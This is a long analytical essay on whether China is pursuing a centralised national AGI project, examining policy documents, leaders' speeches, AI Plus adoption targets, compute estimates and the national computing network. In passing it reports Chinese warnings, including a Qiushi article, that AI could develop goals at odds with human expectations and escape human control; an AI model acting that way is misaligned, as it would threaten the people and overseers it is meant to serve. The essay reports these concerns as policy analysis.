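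The industry ministry, MIIT, interpreted the sentence modestly. It made 通用人工智能 a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects were to set up data centres with 1,024 accelerators by 2025. At the speed assumed earlier for Huawei's chips, 1,024 of them would take about 55 years to complete a training run as large as Grok 4's.

Xi held a second study session on AI in April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its R1 model. Both sides in the dispute over China's intentions cite the session. Jamestown quotes Xi's call to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and takes it as tacit endorsement of AGI. In *China's AI Strategy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) quotes the state television headline, which told officials to "maintain an application-oriented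 approach", and concludes that China is racing to spread AI through its economy.

The official readout contains both ideas. In it, Xi also invokes the whole-nation system, the method China used for its bomb programme, and calls for a concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software. This is the language of a national project, but the project's aim is to make China independent of foreign suppliers. Xi is asking for concentrated work on producing chips, which is different from concentrating the finished chips with one developer.

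In August 2025 the State Council issued its opinions on "AI Plus" (人工智能+), an initiative to put AI to use throughout the economy. Wang Yuanfeng, writing in the Chinese newspaper Huanqiu, lists the areas it covers as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. The opinions set these targets, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a South Korean report:

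| Year | Target |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents above 70% |
| 2030 | Adoption above 90% |
| 2035 | Full entry into an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" |

An AI agent is a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, such as booking a trip. The first two targets measure how widely people use AI and don't require any level of capability. China could meet them with models a year behind the American ones if they were cheap and reliable, and building the world's most capable model would not guarantee meeting them. An official whose career depends on these numbers will want chips for hospitals and factories in his province and has no reason to give them up for a training run elsewhere.

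Adoption on this scale takes a great deal of compute. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance's Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, up from 63 trillion at the end of 2025. Large models often use only some of their parameters for each token. If Doubao's use 10 billion on average, the rule of two operations per parameter per token gives:

2 × 10^10 × 1.8 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP per day

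The Grok 4 training run would take 5 × 10^24 FLOP per day if spread over 100 days. So serving one company's users may take a large fraction of a frontier training run's daily compute, every day of the year. The 10 billion figure is a guess, and the real figure could be several times higher, but repeated text takes less compute to process because the system can store some of the earlier work. Either way, a government that wants both AI agents everywhere by 2030 and a frontier AGI project must divide the same scarce chips between them.

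### The plans and speeches of 2026

At his first formal meeting of the year with ministers and provincial officials, Xi ranked AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet as an epoch-making technology. This account comes from Zhao Minglan, a Chinese-language blogger, so the exact wording is uncertain. The comparison fits either side's view of China, because electricity transformed economies but did so through widespread use in factories and homes rather than through one country building the largest generator.

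The 15th Five-Year Plan followed in March. Yang Jianlei (2026) quotes its central passage on AI in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article in a party journal. The plan calls for China to exploit its rich data, complete industrial system and wide range of uses, to "deepen and expand" AI Plus, and to bring about a "revolutionary leap" in productive forces. The passage doesn't mention 通用人工智能 (AGI), and the leap it promises is economic. A plan of this size covers hundreds of technologies, so even a line on AGI in another chapter would carry less weight than the prominence it gives AI Plus. The government's work report for 2026 similarly promised "new forms of the intelligent economy", a phrase that Wang says had not appeared in a work report before.

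On 21 October China issued opinions on combining scientific and industrial innovation, which give a better idea of how AI ranks among Beijing's technological goals. OhmyNews' *AI 버블론 속 '커브길 추월'에 나선 중국* describes them as instructions for carrying out the rest of the five-year plan. They call for "decisive breakthroughs" in semiconductors, machine tools, precision instruments and advanced materials, and list quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces, physical AI (AI that controls machines such as robots) and 6G as industries of the future. AI Plus is in neither group but at the end of a third list, on modernising traditional industries. This placement suggests that the leadership does not see human-level AI as the decisive technology of the next few years.

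The opinions also direct that companies should normally lead national science projects with a clear industrial goal. Ministries and a party commission led the bomb programme. A state-led AGI project could still exist outside these rules, but research policy in 2026 is generally moving away from the 1960s model.

Xi visited Ulanqab, a data centre hub in Inner Mongolia, on 16 October, a week after the party and government issued guidelines for the national computing network. He praised the region's progress but warned against disorderly expansion and cut-throat competition, according to Ginger River's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. He would give the same warning about an overheated solar or electric car industry, whereas a leader in a hurry to reach AGI might well accept some waste.

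Party journals published longer discussions of where AI is going. In May 2026 *Qiushi* ran an article by Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. He writes that AI has reached human or even superhuman performance in some fields and is moving from "passive training" to "self-evolution" (自主进化). He supports the claim about self-evolution by observing that leading developers now update their models every few weeks instead of every few months. Faster updates don't by themselves show recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, although the phrase sounds like it when read alone. Yu argues that Chinese teams can catch up, or even pull ahead, within one or two update cycles.

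Yu's remarks on scale matter more for centralisation. He accepts that more compute still produces better models overall, but he sees diminishing returns and thinks efficiency is becoming more important, with DeepSeek as his example. He adds that the price of running mainstream models has fallen by 99% in three years, which has led people to use them for more purposes. His view gives much less reason to pool the country's chips than the belief that the largest training run will win.

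Yang goes further and rejects the goal itself. He writes that people want a technical system that extends human abilities, not a "mind" independent of humanity, and he calls AI a new tool of production. He dismisses both the fear that machines will replace people and the belief that algorithms can solve everything. He hopes foreign restrictions will free China from the Western habit of piling up compute and electricity.

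Yet Yang also lists the whole-nation system among China's advantages because it can concentrate forces in key fields, coordinate resources and prevent wasteful duplication. He says it also protects long and risky basic research. Calls to concentrate resources are common in Chinese AI policy, but Yang's support for doing so isn't support for an AGI project, because he doesn't want the kind of AI that such a project would build.

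### Warnings about political control and human survival

From July 2026 the party press wrote more about AI as a danger. Zhong Yan's commentary on the Hugging Face break-in in the United States cites the physicist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of complete loss of control at 10% to 20%, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. Zhong sides with those who consider the risk real. He blames the break-in partly on a market-driven approach that neglects safety. He calls for faster regulation and explicitly rules out giving up on development.

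Zhong also reports that Xi, at the World AI Conference that month, called for open and innovative development, greater awareness of risk so that AI stays "safe and controllable", exchange between civilisations, and better global governance. These points are broad enough to suit almost any AI policy, but they show that by the summer the danger of losing control of AI was an acceptable subject for the party press.

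China's security services put political stability first. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) reports his warning that AI could be an immediate risk to the party's hold on power. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Beijing, unlike Silicon Valley, worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart. But The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same dangers that American researchers describe.

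The strongest warning came in an article that *Qiushi* published on about 16 November, which said that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives several reactions to the article. Matt Sheehan, the China specialist cited earlier on the NDRC, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. In English, "intelligence explosion" means that AI improves itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a burst of progress, but on either reading the article refers to a threat to human survival.

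The article matters to the dispute because, as ChinaTalk's Believer argues, people who do not expect transformative AI have no reason to fear that it will kill them. If *Qiushi*'s editors take the danger seriously, they presumably think such AI is possible, and the Skeptic can no longer say that nobody near the leadership does. This argument does not show which policy China would choose, since a government that believes in an intelligence explosion may decide to prevent one, let private companies take the risk, or bring the work under its own control. The article does not call for slowing down, and readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

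Within ten days the party press returned to its usual themes. People's Daily's *The intelligent economy* (2026), published on 26 November, describes AI as an engine of growth, with robotic arms in factories and driverless trucks in mines. On the same day Study Times, the newspaper of the Central Party School, ran a front-page article by Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the state security ministry. According to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), Fu wrote that security competition is shifting from equipment to algorithms. He wants the party to tighten its central leadership over national security and build up strategic reserves of materials.

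Fu does propose a national AI system, which would combine data from government departments and industries to detect technological, financial, biological and computer threats in real time. Such a system could become large and secretive, and need many chips and its own data centres. Analysts who found evidence of it might mistake this security project for a hidden AGI programme.

Gao Wen directs the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. In February 2025 he wrote in People's Daily that the world was in transition from weak AI to strong AI, and called AI a "strategic commanding height" in great-power competition. ChinaTalk's Believer presents this as race rhetoric, and adds that Gao once briefed Xi on AI. At a forum in Hong Kong in December 2026, he opposed holding back AI out of fear. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their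 design or change their own goals, according to SIA's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of news agency and newspaper reports. Gao thinks the stakes are high and wants China to move fast, but he does not call for a single national project in these remarks.

### Jamestown's case and the case against it

Jamestown argues that frontier research and adoption are parts of one strategy. Adoption brings in income and public support that sustain the research, and the research frees China from dependence on foreign models. The state builds data centres, funds institutes and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba turn the results into products. On this view, officials' statements about using AI in factories are also about AGI, because the party expects adoption to lead to it.

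The Chinese state has some interest in AGI. In official texts, China's leaders demand breakthroughs in basic theory as well as applications, and they clearly do not want to remain behind the United States. The state also pays for some research aimed at human-level AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry, aims to build agents with the core cognitive abilities of a person.

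The evidence does not support Jamestown's larger claim that AGI is a top-priority project. One of its main pieces of evidence is a June 2025 meeting at which MIIT told officials to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models". Jamestown concludes that AGI had become part of the operating system of industrial strategy. But "general large model" (通用大模型) is the everyday Chinese term for a model like ChatGPT, as opposed to one made for steelworks or banks. It shares the word for "general" with the Chinese term for AGI but has little else in common with it.

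Jamestown's treatment of AI Plus has the same problem. It quotes the opinions on intelligent agents, scientific models, "AI-native enterprises" and the intelligent economy, and calls these capabilities "AGI-adjacent". None of the quoted phrases contains 通用人工智能 (AGI). They describe a country that uses AI for almost everything. That would be a huge change and might well require better models than China has, but it would not require human-level AI. Governments without any AGI programme have published similar lists.

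The critics' arguments also have weaknesses. Rinehart relies heavily on the translated readout of April 2025 and says little about the demands in it for basic research and independent chips. He also cites ChinaTalk's account of the 2024 session of China's parliament, where most delegates saw AGI as a distant goal, though some had supported an AGI moonshot a year earlier. Delegates' proposals are a fair guide to elite opinion, but delegates do not decide national strategy.

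In The Wire China, Kristy Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh base their case partly on the views of China's influential policy advisers. They write that most of these advisers regard current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not a sufficient one, and that it is unclear whether the top leaders want AGI. That was a reasonable description of 2025, but advisers can change their minds quickly, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger than those the advisers were judging. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh's observation that the leaders had not made AGI a national target has held up better, because it is based on published policy.

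ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic in the debate. It finds no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon, and notes that Xi praises the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite" without applying it to an AGI project. It also objects to asking whether "China" is racing, since some founders dream of AGI while officials prefer practical results. The Skeptic's position fits the texts better, including those published since, because they give dates and percentages for AI adoption but not for AGI.

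### Whether public language hides the real aim

A government that wanted AGI might prefer not to say so. In early 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang promised that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" over AI. ChinaTalk's Believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to avoid alarming Washington. China does keep important arrangements secret, including the NDRC's role in coordinating AI policy. One would therefore expect public plans to omit AGI whether China had a hidden project or no project.

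Beijing's published orders are more informative than what it leaves unsaid. Ministries, provinces and state companies spend money according to AI Plus, and officials are answerable for its targets. If the leadership secretly wanted most of the country's accelerators for one developer, it would be telling thousands of officials to compete with its own project for chips. It could do this briefly as cover, but the project would lose a lot of compute. A small secret programme, with perhaps a few per cent of the national stock, would not create this conflict, and public texts could not reveal it.

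Official statements can also be exaggerated. A province that calls its industrial subsidies an AGI plan may attract companies and please its superiors. Qian warns against mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, chiefly with reference to central policy documents. For example, Beijing calls data a strategic asset, but China's industry for post-training data is still much less developed than America's. Her essay is about capabilities, but the same caution applies to intentions, since announcing an AGI goal costs much less than building a computing cluster.

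### How views changed in late 2026

The American incidents and the talks between Trump and Xi changed the debate about risk more than the debate about an AGI project. On 20 November, the day after he and Xi met in Shenzhen, Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary added that they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's account of the meeting is short and adds little detail. China could agree to guardrails and still have an AGI project, just as countries could build missiles under arms control agreements.

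Opinion has shifted more on what Chinese companies believe. jacquesthibs describes them as increasingly "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they expect human-level AI but don't take seriously the idea of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human ability. He points to company leaders who now talk openly about recursive self-improvement. This is his impression, and he thinks opinion could shift quickly. He doesn't claim that the state has adopted the companies' goal.

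Some American commentators expect the leadership's fear of AI to slow Chinese companies down. On 23 November The New York Times published an opinion article predicting that China would panic over AI and clamp down on its own developers. *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China’s AI*, a reply in the party-run newspaper Global Times, calls this fiction and presents AI Plus as proof of a steady policy. The reply is propaganda, but the policy it describes matches the one in the plans. The companies should be more worried by *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, a commentary by Yu Yongjie (2026) in Beijing Youth Daily, in which he writes that Chinese people fear AI less because they trust the state to correct any force that threatens society's basic welfare.

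A clampdown could also lead to centralisation. If the leaders decided that advanced AI was too dangerous to leave to private firms, they might put the strongest models and the chips behind them under state control. They would initially be seeking safety and political control, but the result could look much like a national AGI project from outside, and might become one. Chen's essay and the November *Qiushi* article make this somewhat more plausible than it was in 2025.

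In early 2025 ChinaTalk wrote that a radical centralisation of resources and a new tone in public statements could together signal a race to AGI. The tone has since changed, but mainly in statements about AI's dangers. Neither side of the debate cites a statement in which China's leaders tell the owners of the country's chips to hand them to a single developer.

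## How the national computing network works

The plan for a national computing network comes closer to centralisation than any other policy Beijing has published. If it works, officials will be able to see most of the country's data centres on one system and move computing work between them. The plan grew out of an older building programme that had more to do with cheap electricity than with AGI.

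### East Data, West Computing

Beijing launched East Data, West Computing (东数西算) in February 2022, nine months before the release of ChatGPT. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, a study for an Estonian security think tank, traces the plan to an NDRC paper of March 2020. He calls it China's fourth great transfer project, after those that moved water, electricity and gas across the country. Most demand for computing comes from the rich coastal cities, where land and power are expensive, while the west has cheap land, plenty of renewable energy and cooler weather.

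Cool weather saves data centres a lot of electricity. Engineers measure a data centre's overhead by its power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity the whole site uses divided by the electricity that reaches the computers. China's average was 1.5 in 2021, so an average site with 100 megawatts of computers drew 150 megawatts in total. The programme required data centres in western China to get below 1.2, which would cut the total for the same site to under 120 megawatts.

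The plan names eight regions as hubs and, within them, ten clusters where data centres should go:

| Hub | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou |
| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing |
| Guizhou | Gui'an |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger |
| Gansu | Qingyang |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei |

The first three hubs are near the big coastal cities and suit work that needs a quick response. The last four are in poorer inland regions and suit work that can tolerate a short delay, such as training a model or processing an archive of images.

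The data centres in a hub are near each other but don't share a common owner. Hanso lists Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, the three state carriers and several banks among the investors. ByteDance has invested in Wuhu and the southern hub, and Tencent in Ningxia and Guizhou. Each company can run its own buildings for its own customers, so the locations of the clusters reveal little about who controls China's compute.

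The programme built data centres faster than it found work for them. Hanso cites a Beijing telecoms association, which found that many western sites mainly stored data and did little computing. Chinese analysts began to call the result "East Data, West Storage". Some jobs could not run in the west because the software was incompatible, or because they needed accelerators and the site had only ordinary processors. Renting a private line of one gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, and for some jobs the line made up 75% of the total cost. Data from Qingyang also took an indirect route to the coast, going west to Lanzhou and then back south-east to Xi'an.

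### The parts of the network

The national computing network is Beijing's response to these problems. Its four main parts are an inventory of data centres, fast links between them, software that assigns jobs to them, and a market where customers can rent their capacity.

The inventory came first because officials did not know exactly how much compute the country had or how much of it was in use. MIIT uses the China Computing Platform for this inventory. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, says it now connects the platforms of 31 provinces and lets officials check how much compute exists and how it is running. The NDA's own platform monitored 1,129 computing facilities by the end of 2025, according to Global Times (2026).

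The links are optical cables reserved for, or suited to, heavy traffic between data centres. By June 2026 China had more than 70 of these links between hubs and major cities, and the government had approved 17 regional nodes where separate computing networks can connect, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026).

Scheduling software compares a customer's job with the free capacity on the network. The planners want three tiers of data centre: large hubs, regional sites and small "edge" sites close to users. Liu Gang, an economist at Nankai University, told Global Times that a self-driving car needs a nearby computer because it must react at once, while less urgent data processing can go to the west. Distance alone makes the west too slow only for the most urgent work, but every switch and queue on the way adds to the delay.

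The network's market resembles an online shop. MIIT's platform includes a "computing supermarket" with more than 2,000 products, over 300 AI models and more than 10,000 registered firms. Economic Information Daily (2026), a newspaper of the Xinhua news agency, reports that the authorities are also trying out "computing banks" and want to make compute cheaper and easier for small firms to use. Some local governments offer vouchers that cover part of the cost of compute.

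### One job, from request to result

Suppose a car-parts maker in Shanghai wants to adapt an existing AI model to spot cracks in photographs of metal castings. It needs 64 AI chips for a week and has 10 terabytes of photographs. It can't find available chips in Shanghai at an acceptable price, so it goes to a national platform and enters the type and number of chips it needs, the dates and the software.

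The platform searches the capacity offered by data centres and finds a suitable block in Qingyang, about 1,400 kilometres away. The type of chip matters as well as the number. If the firm wrote its program for Nvidia chips and Qingyang has only Huawei ones, its engineers must rewrite parts of the program or look elsewhere. The firm accepts the price, perhaps uses a voucher, and signs a contract with the data centre's operator.

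Then it has to move the photographs. Ten terabytes is 80 trillion bits:

- at 1 Gbps, 8 × 10^13 ÷ 10^9 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours
- at 10 Gbps, a little over two hours
- at 400 Gbps, 200 seconds, if the firm had the whole line to itself

The firm needs a fast line for an afternoon rather than a month. The government's November 2026 plan therefore calls for network services that customers can rent by the hour or on demand. Once the data arrives, the operator in Qingyang runs the job on its own machines and bills for the time. The adapted model is only a few gigabytes, so even the slow line can send it back to Shanghai within a minute.

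The platform in this example is a broker. It does not own the chips, and the operator may reject the job or give the chips to a customer who pays more. Real jobs probably differ in the details because each platform has its own procedures, but published descriptions of products, customers and billing fit this pattern much better than one in which officials assign chips.

Much of China's AI work never passes through such a platform. When someone asks ByteDance's chatbot a question, ByteDance's own software chooses the server. The large AI companies have long assigned computing jobs within their own networks, as the state now wants to do between networks, so they need the public system less than a parts maker does.

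### How much compute the platforms reach

China had 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to the NDA's annual report. The NDA's platform could schedule 110,000 PFLOPS of it, or about 7%. If all of that worked as one machine at 35% of its peak speed, it would complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 150 days:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.35 × 1.1 × 10^20) ≈ 1.3 × 10^7 seconds

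This compute is spread over many sites with different chips, so it would not work as one machine. But 7% of the national stock is still a lot.

Monitoring has gone much further than scheduling. In August 2026 the NDA's platform covered 1.45 million PFLOPS, according to the Shanghai business news service 第一财经 (*全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻*, 2026). That was about two-thirds of the 2.19 million PFLOPS China had in June. Gao Wen of Peng Cheng Laboratory gave a similar figure in July, saying that about 70% of the country's computing resources are in a single database that updates in real time (China Daily, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*, 2026).

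The NDA is only one of several operators. By September 2026 China had at least four national systems with overlapping jobs:

| System | Latest figures |
|---|---|
| The NDA's trial platform for monitoring and scheduling | 1.45 million PFLOPS monitored (August 2026), 110,000 schedulable (end of 2025) |
| MIIT's China Computing Platform | 31 provinces connected, over 10,000 registered firms (September 2026) |
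| National computing internet service platform | 362,000 PFLOPS pooled (end of September 2026) |
| National supercomputing internet | Over 100,000 accelerators offered through its Zhengzhou node (July 2026) |

The figure of 362,000 PFLOPS on the computing internet platform comes from an MIIT committee official quoted in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026). That is 14% of the 2.59 million PFLOPS China had by then. This figure and the one from nine months earlier come from different systems, so they don't show that the schedulable share doubled. "Pooled" compute may include capacity that the platform has only registered. The same data centre may also appear in several of these systems, so the figures can't be added together.

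The supercomputing internet links computing centres and sells their capacity to outside users. Its "core node" in Zhengzhou, Henan province, opened in July 2026. Global Times (2026), citing the Securities Times, reports that the node can offer more than 100,000 accelerators, the network's largest pool. If they match Huawei's Ascend 910C, their combined peak speed is about 80,000 PFLOPS, or just under 4% of the national total in June 2026. Like Sugon's cluster design of the same size, they would need about seven months for the Grok 4 training run, assuming they were all in one place and had no other work.

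It is unclear how many of the 100,000 chips are at Zhengzhou. China Media Group (2026), the state broadcaster, wrote soon afterwards that "tens of thousands" of Chinese-made AI chips were running there. Both statements could be true if some of the chips are at other sites or not yet switched on. Anyone looking for a centralised AGI project should watch Zhengzhou more closely than the rest of the network, because it has a large pool of chips and is also responsible for scheduling resources nationally. But so far the reports describe a centre that matches supply with demand and helps new businesses, and they name no lead developer.

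### What "schedulable" means

The NDA's 7% figure for schedulable compute could mean that officials can order a data centre to drop its current work and run a job of their choice. It could also mean only that the data centre has connected its booking system to the platform, so that a customer elsewhere can rent whatever capacity is free. The published summary of the NDA's report does not define "schedulable". It states only that this compute supports the economy, major scientific research and government services.

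Other evidence favours the second meaning. In August 2026 more than 20 scheduling organisations joined the NDA's platform, which would improve its scheduling services, according to the announcement. So the NDA does not do all the scheduling itself. It seems to provide a common system on which separate operators can offer capacity from their own pools of machines. The NDA also still calls it a "trial and verification" platform.

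Gao's timetable also suggests that officials cannot yet move work freely between data centres with different owners. He divides the work into three stages, and only the first, the database, is mostly finished. In the second stage, over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate jobs among selected participants, at first inside companies or between firms that cooperate. In the third, which he thinks could take one or two decades, jobs would move between providers without the user knowing where they run.

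Several groups set priorities. Operators decide what to offer and at what price, and customers decide what to buy. Local governments favour certain users through vouchers and subsidies, and ministries decide which facilities and research projects get public money. In September the State Council told officials to strengthen monitoring and scheduling, but also to help companies combine resources and to match supply and demand better. Economic Information Daily interprets this as a call for the market to play a bigger role.

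Beijing has more influence over the state carriers. Science and Technology Daily (2026) reports that the November plan requires officials to assess the telecom companies on how well they serve national strategy. A carrier's managers would find it hard to refuse a request from the central government, even if the platform's rules allowed them to. "Schedulable" could therefore soon mean that the government can direct how the carriers' compute is used.

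### The Six Networks programme

In 2026 the leadership made the computing network part of a much larger building programme called the Six Networks, which also covers water, electricity, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. On 28 April the Politburo called for the networks to be planned and built, and it returned to the subject on 30 July. The Straits Times, in *Six Networks*, says this is the first time China has put its largest infrastructure projects into one programme.

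The NDRC expects the computing network to bring in 4 trillion yuan (about $580 billion) of additional direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to China Media Group. The NDRC expects about 5 trillion yuan for underground pipes and more than 5 trillion for the electricity grid. The Straits Times cites a China Securities estimate of more than 26 trillion yuan for all six networks, which would make computing about 15% of the total.

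The government's main stated reason for the programme is economic. Xinhua's *China's massive infrastructure push targets domestic demand, growth stabilization* (2026) presents it as a way to raise domestic demand and stabilise growth. Among projects under way, it mentions a China Mobile data centre in Taizhou, Zhejiang, that will cost a billion yuan and hold over 1,000 servers. If each server has eight accelerators, a common design, the site will have about 8,000 accelerators, or 4% of what the Grok 4 run would need. A stimulus programme needs many projects like this spread across many places, but planners of an AGI project would want the chips together.

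The Straits Times gives more weight to rivalry with the United States, which it says has made infrastructure a strategic priority for Beijing. Both motives are probably real, and the same data centre can help China beat the United States in AI and give construction firms work. But the economic motive affects where the chips go, because provincial governments will judge the programme partly by what gets built in their territory.

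MIIT's five-year plan for the telecoms industry sets a target for total AI compute. *工信部：2030年全面建成新一代通信网* (祝, 2026) reports that it should rise from 1,590 EFLOPS in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030, a sixfold increase, or about 44% a year. China had already reached 2,592 EFLOPS by the end of September 2026, so it needs growth of about 37% a year from then on to meet the target. *China's Telecom Blueprint Pairs 6G Ambitions With AI Infrastructure Push*, from City News Service, adds that the plan calls for inference capacity to follow demand from applications and for more use of Chinese chips. Because the target covers total compute, China could meet it without building a cluster fit for a frontier training run.

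### The October opinions

On 9 October the party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued their *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026). "New quality productive forces" is Xi's phrase for growth that comes from technology and higher productivity. A document from both bodies carries more authority than a ministry's plan. The computing network takes up one clause in one of the document's 19 measures, though foreign newsletters presented the whole document as guidance on the network. Under that clause, officials are to carry out East Data, West Computing and build the national computing network and a national blockchain network. The clause appears under a heading on joining the digital economy with the "real" one, meaning factories, farms and services.

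The next measure, on AI Plus, calls for an efficient supply of compute, algorithms and data, and for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technology, which could include work on AGI. It also calls for AI in every industry and names smart cars, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots as products. The document invokes the whole-nation system in a measure about key manufacturing supply chains, with no mention of a shared pool of accelerators.

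*中共中央印發《關於發展新質生產力的意見》 促五大創新推19舉措*, 許's summary for a Hong Kong news site, highlights the policy's instructions for implementation. Regions and ministries must follow the party's central leadership and treat the whole country as "one chessboard" (全国一盘棋), which in Chinese politics means that local interests give way to a national plan. The phrase would suit an order to pool chips well, but the same passage also tells officials to adapt to local conditions and give different guidance to different regions. Party documents have paired these two demands for decades, and the pairing leaves provinces considerable discretion.

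### The November roadmap

The *Implementation Plan for Building a New-Generation Communications Network* (2026) has the most detail on compute scheduling of any plan. MIIT, CAC and the NDRC published it on 26 November with the State Council's approval. Most of it covers mobile networks, satellites and undersea cables, but the part on AI requires officials to build a "nationally unified" platform for monitoring and scheduling compute.

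That order is a little odd, because MIIT had announced in September that its existing platform had achieved unified monitoring and that the country's compute was basically "one network, one chessboard". The NDA also had a national platform. The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants to merge or connect the rival systems, though the plan doesn't say which ministry would run the combined system. The Straits Times lists coordination between departments among the main difficulties of the Six Networks. If the leadership were urgently concentrating compute, it would presumably have decided earlier which ministry should keep track of the chips.

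The plan gives the platform's purpose as a better match between supply and demand for compute and network capacity. It also includes several measures that would help anyone who wanted to pool chips:

- It supports companies in the "orderly" construction of clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. A cluster of that size has about a twentieth of the chips needed for the Grok 4 run, although the plan sets no upper limit.
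- It calls for links of 400 and 800 Gbps between the hubs and areas of high demand, with trials at 1,600. The exchange of corrections for a trillion-parameter model, which takes 20 seconds at 800 Gbps, would take 10 at the higher speed.
- It promotes long-distance remote direct memory access, a technique that lets a computer at one site read another's memory without going through its main processor. Ordinary rental hardly needs this, but training one model across several sites does.

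The third item is the plan's best evidence of an interest in joint training. Network scientists such as Liu Yunjie have asked for this kind of technology, and the government has now written some of it into policy. But the plan lists it among other techniques to promote, and companies that adapt medium-sized models could also use it.

The ministries addressed the plan to provincial governments, central departments and centrally owned state companies. They did not address it to private firms, but Xinhua reports that the plan encourages those firms to take part in accordance with the law. The AI part names no AGI programme and gives no user priority access to the compute. However, the ministries marked the published text as abridged, and they might have left out a rule on military or emergency use. The lack of such a rule in the public version is therefore only moderate evidence that none exists.

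### The intended users

Official texts and state media describe a broad range of customers. The NDA mentions research and government services. In Hubei, a province in central China, the main users of computing vouchers are in chip design, health care, technology and animation, according to United Daily News. Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) describes a computing centre in the mountains of Lichuan that serves tourism, local government and a neighbouring station that receives satellite data. It also describes 36 data centres in Langfang, an hour from Beijing, whose customers include Huawei and the online retailer JD.com. Hanso found a system that monitors the hygiene of rice-noodle sellers in Changsha.

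AI developers are also on the list. An analyst quoted by Xinhua puts training large models first among the network's uses, ahead of self-driving cars and finance. Liu Gang says large clusters are particularly important for training. The network could therefore help a company such as DeepSeek rent more chips than it owns, and Hanso reports that DeepSeek's model already runs in the Wuhu cluster. But a developer that rents through the network competes for computing power with the animation studios and the satellite station, and the state's vouchers help those rivals pay.

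In his October article in *Qiushi*, Liu Yunjie wrote that a shortage of compute would hold back the AI industry, smart manufacturing and "even national defense" (Ginger River's translation). He called a network under Chinese control a strategic necessity. He is arguing that the military and industry must be able to get compute when they need it. That would justify some form of military priority, but it does not imply a single developer or the pursuit of AGI.

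### A public utility or a means of seizure

China Daily reports that officials and engineers want computing to become a public utility, as easy to use as a light switch. If the network succeeds, it would arguably make centralisation harder each year. More hospitals and parts makers would get used to renting chips, and they would suffer, and complain, if the government took the chips away. The network also makes idle chips useful to their present owners, who then have less reason to give them up.

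A power grid serves everyone in normal times, but whoever controls it also knows who the users are and can cut them off. During the power shortages of 2021, Chinese provinces rationed electricity to factories to protect homes and other essential users. In a chip shortage, the controllers of a mature computing network could likewise ration computing power to protect the supply to a frontier developer or the army. The computers would keep the same owners, and the market would reopen afterwards.

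To commandeer compute, a government would need to know where the chips are, connect them, control the software that assigns work, and have the authority to remove other users. The network has helped most with knowing where the chips are. A few years ago Beijing had a poor inventory of the country's compute, and it can now monitor about two-thirds of the national total. The new links help connect the chips, but the platforms help control how work is assigned only where owners have connected their own scheduling systems. The authority to remove other users depends on political power, which the party already has.

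Even so, the network would save a determined leadership less work than it appears to. Frontier training needs large clusters of similar chips, which few owners have. The NDA counted only 42 large AI clusters in China at the end of 2025, and officials could contact their owners directly without any platform. The other sites are mostly much smaller. If the 1,129 facilities that the NDA monitored had held every AI chip in China, they would have averaged 1,400 PFLOPS each, equivalent to fewer than 1,800 of Huawei's 910C chips. The real average must be lower. These smaller sites could still help by taking over inference and small experiments, which would free the large clusters for training, but this benefit would be secondary.

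Timing also counts against the idea that Beijing designed the network to seize compute. The network began as a plan to use land and power in western China, before large language models became a political concern, and Gao expects the hardest part to take until the late 2030s or the 2040s. A leadership that expected AGI by 2030 would not wait that long. If Beijing changed its mind, it could still use whatever existed by then, and the inventory alone might save it some months of confusion.

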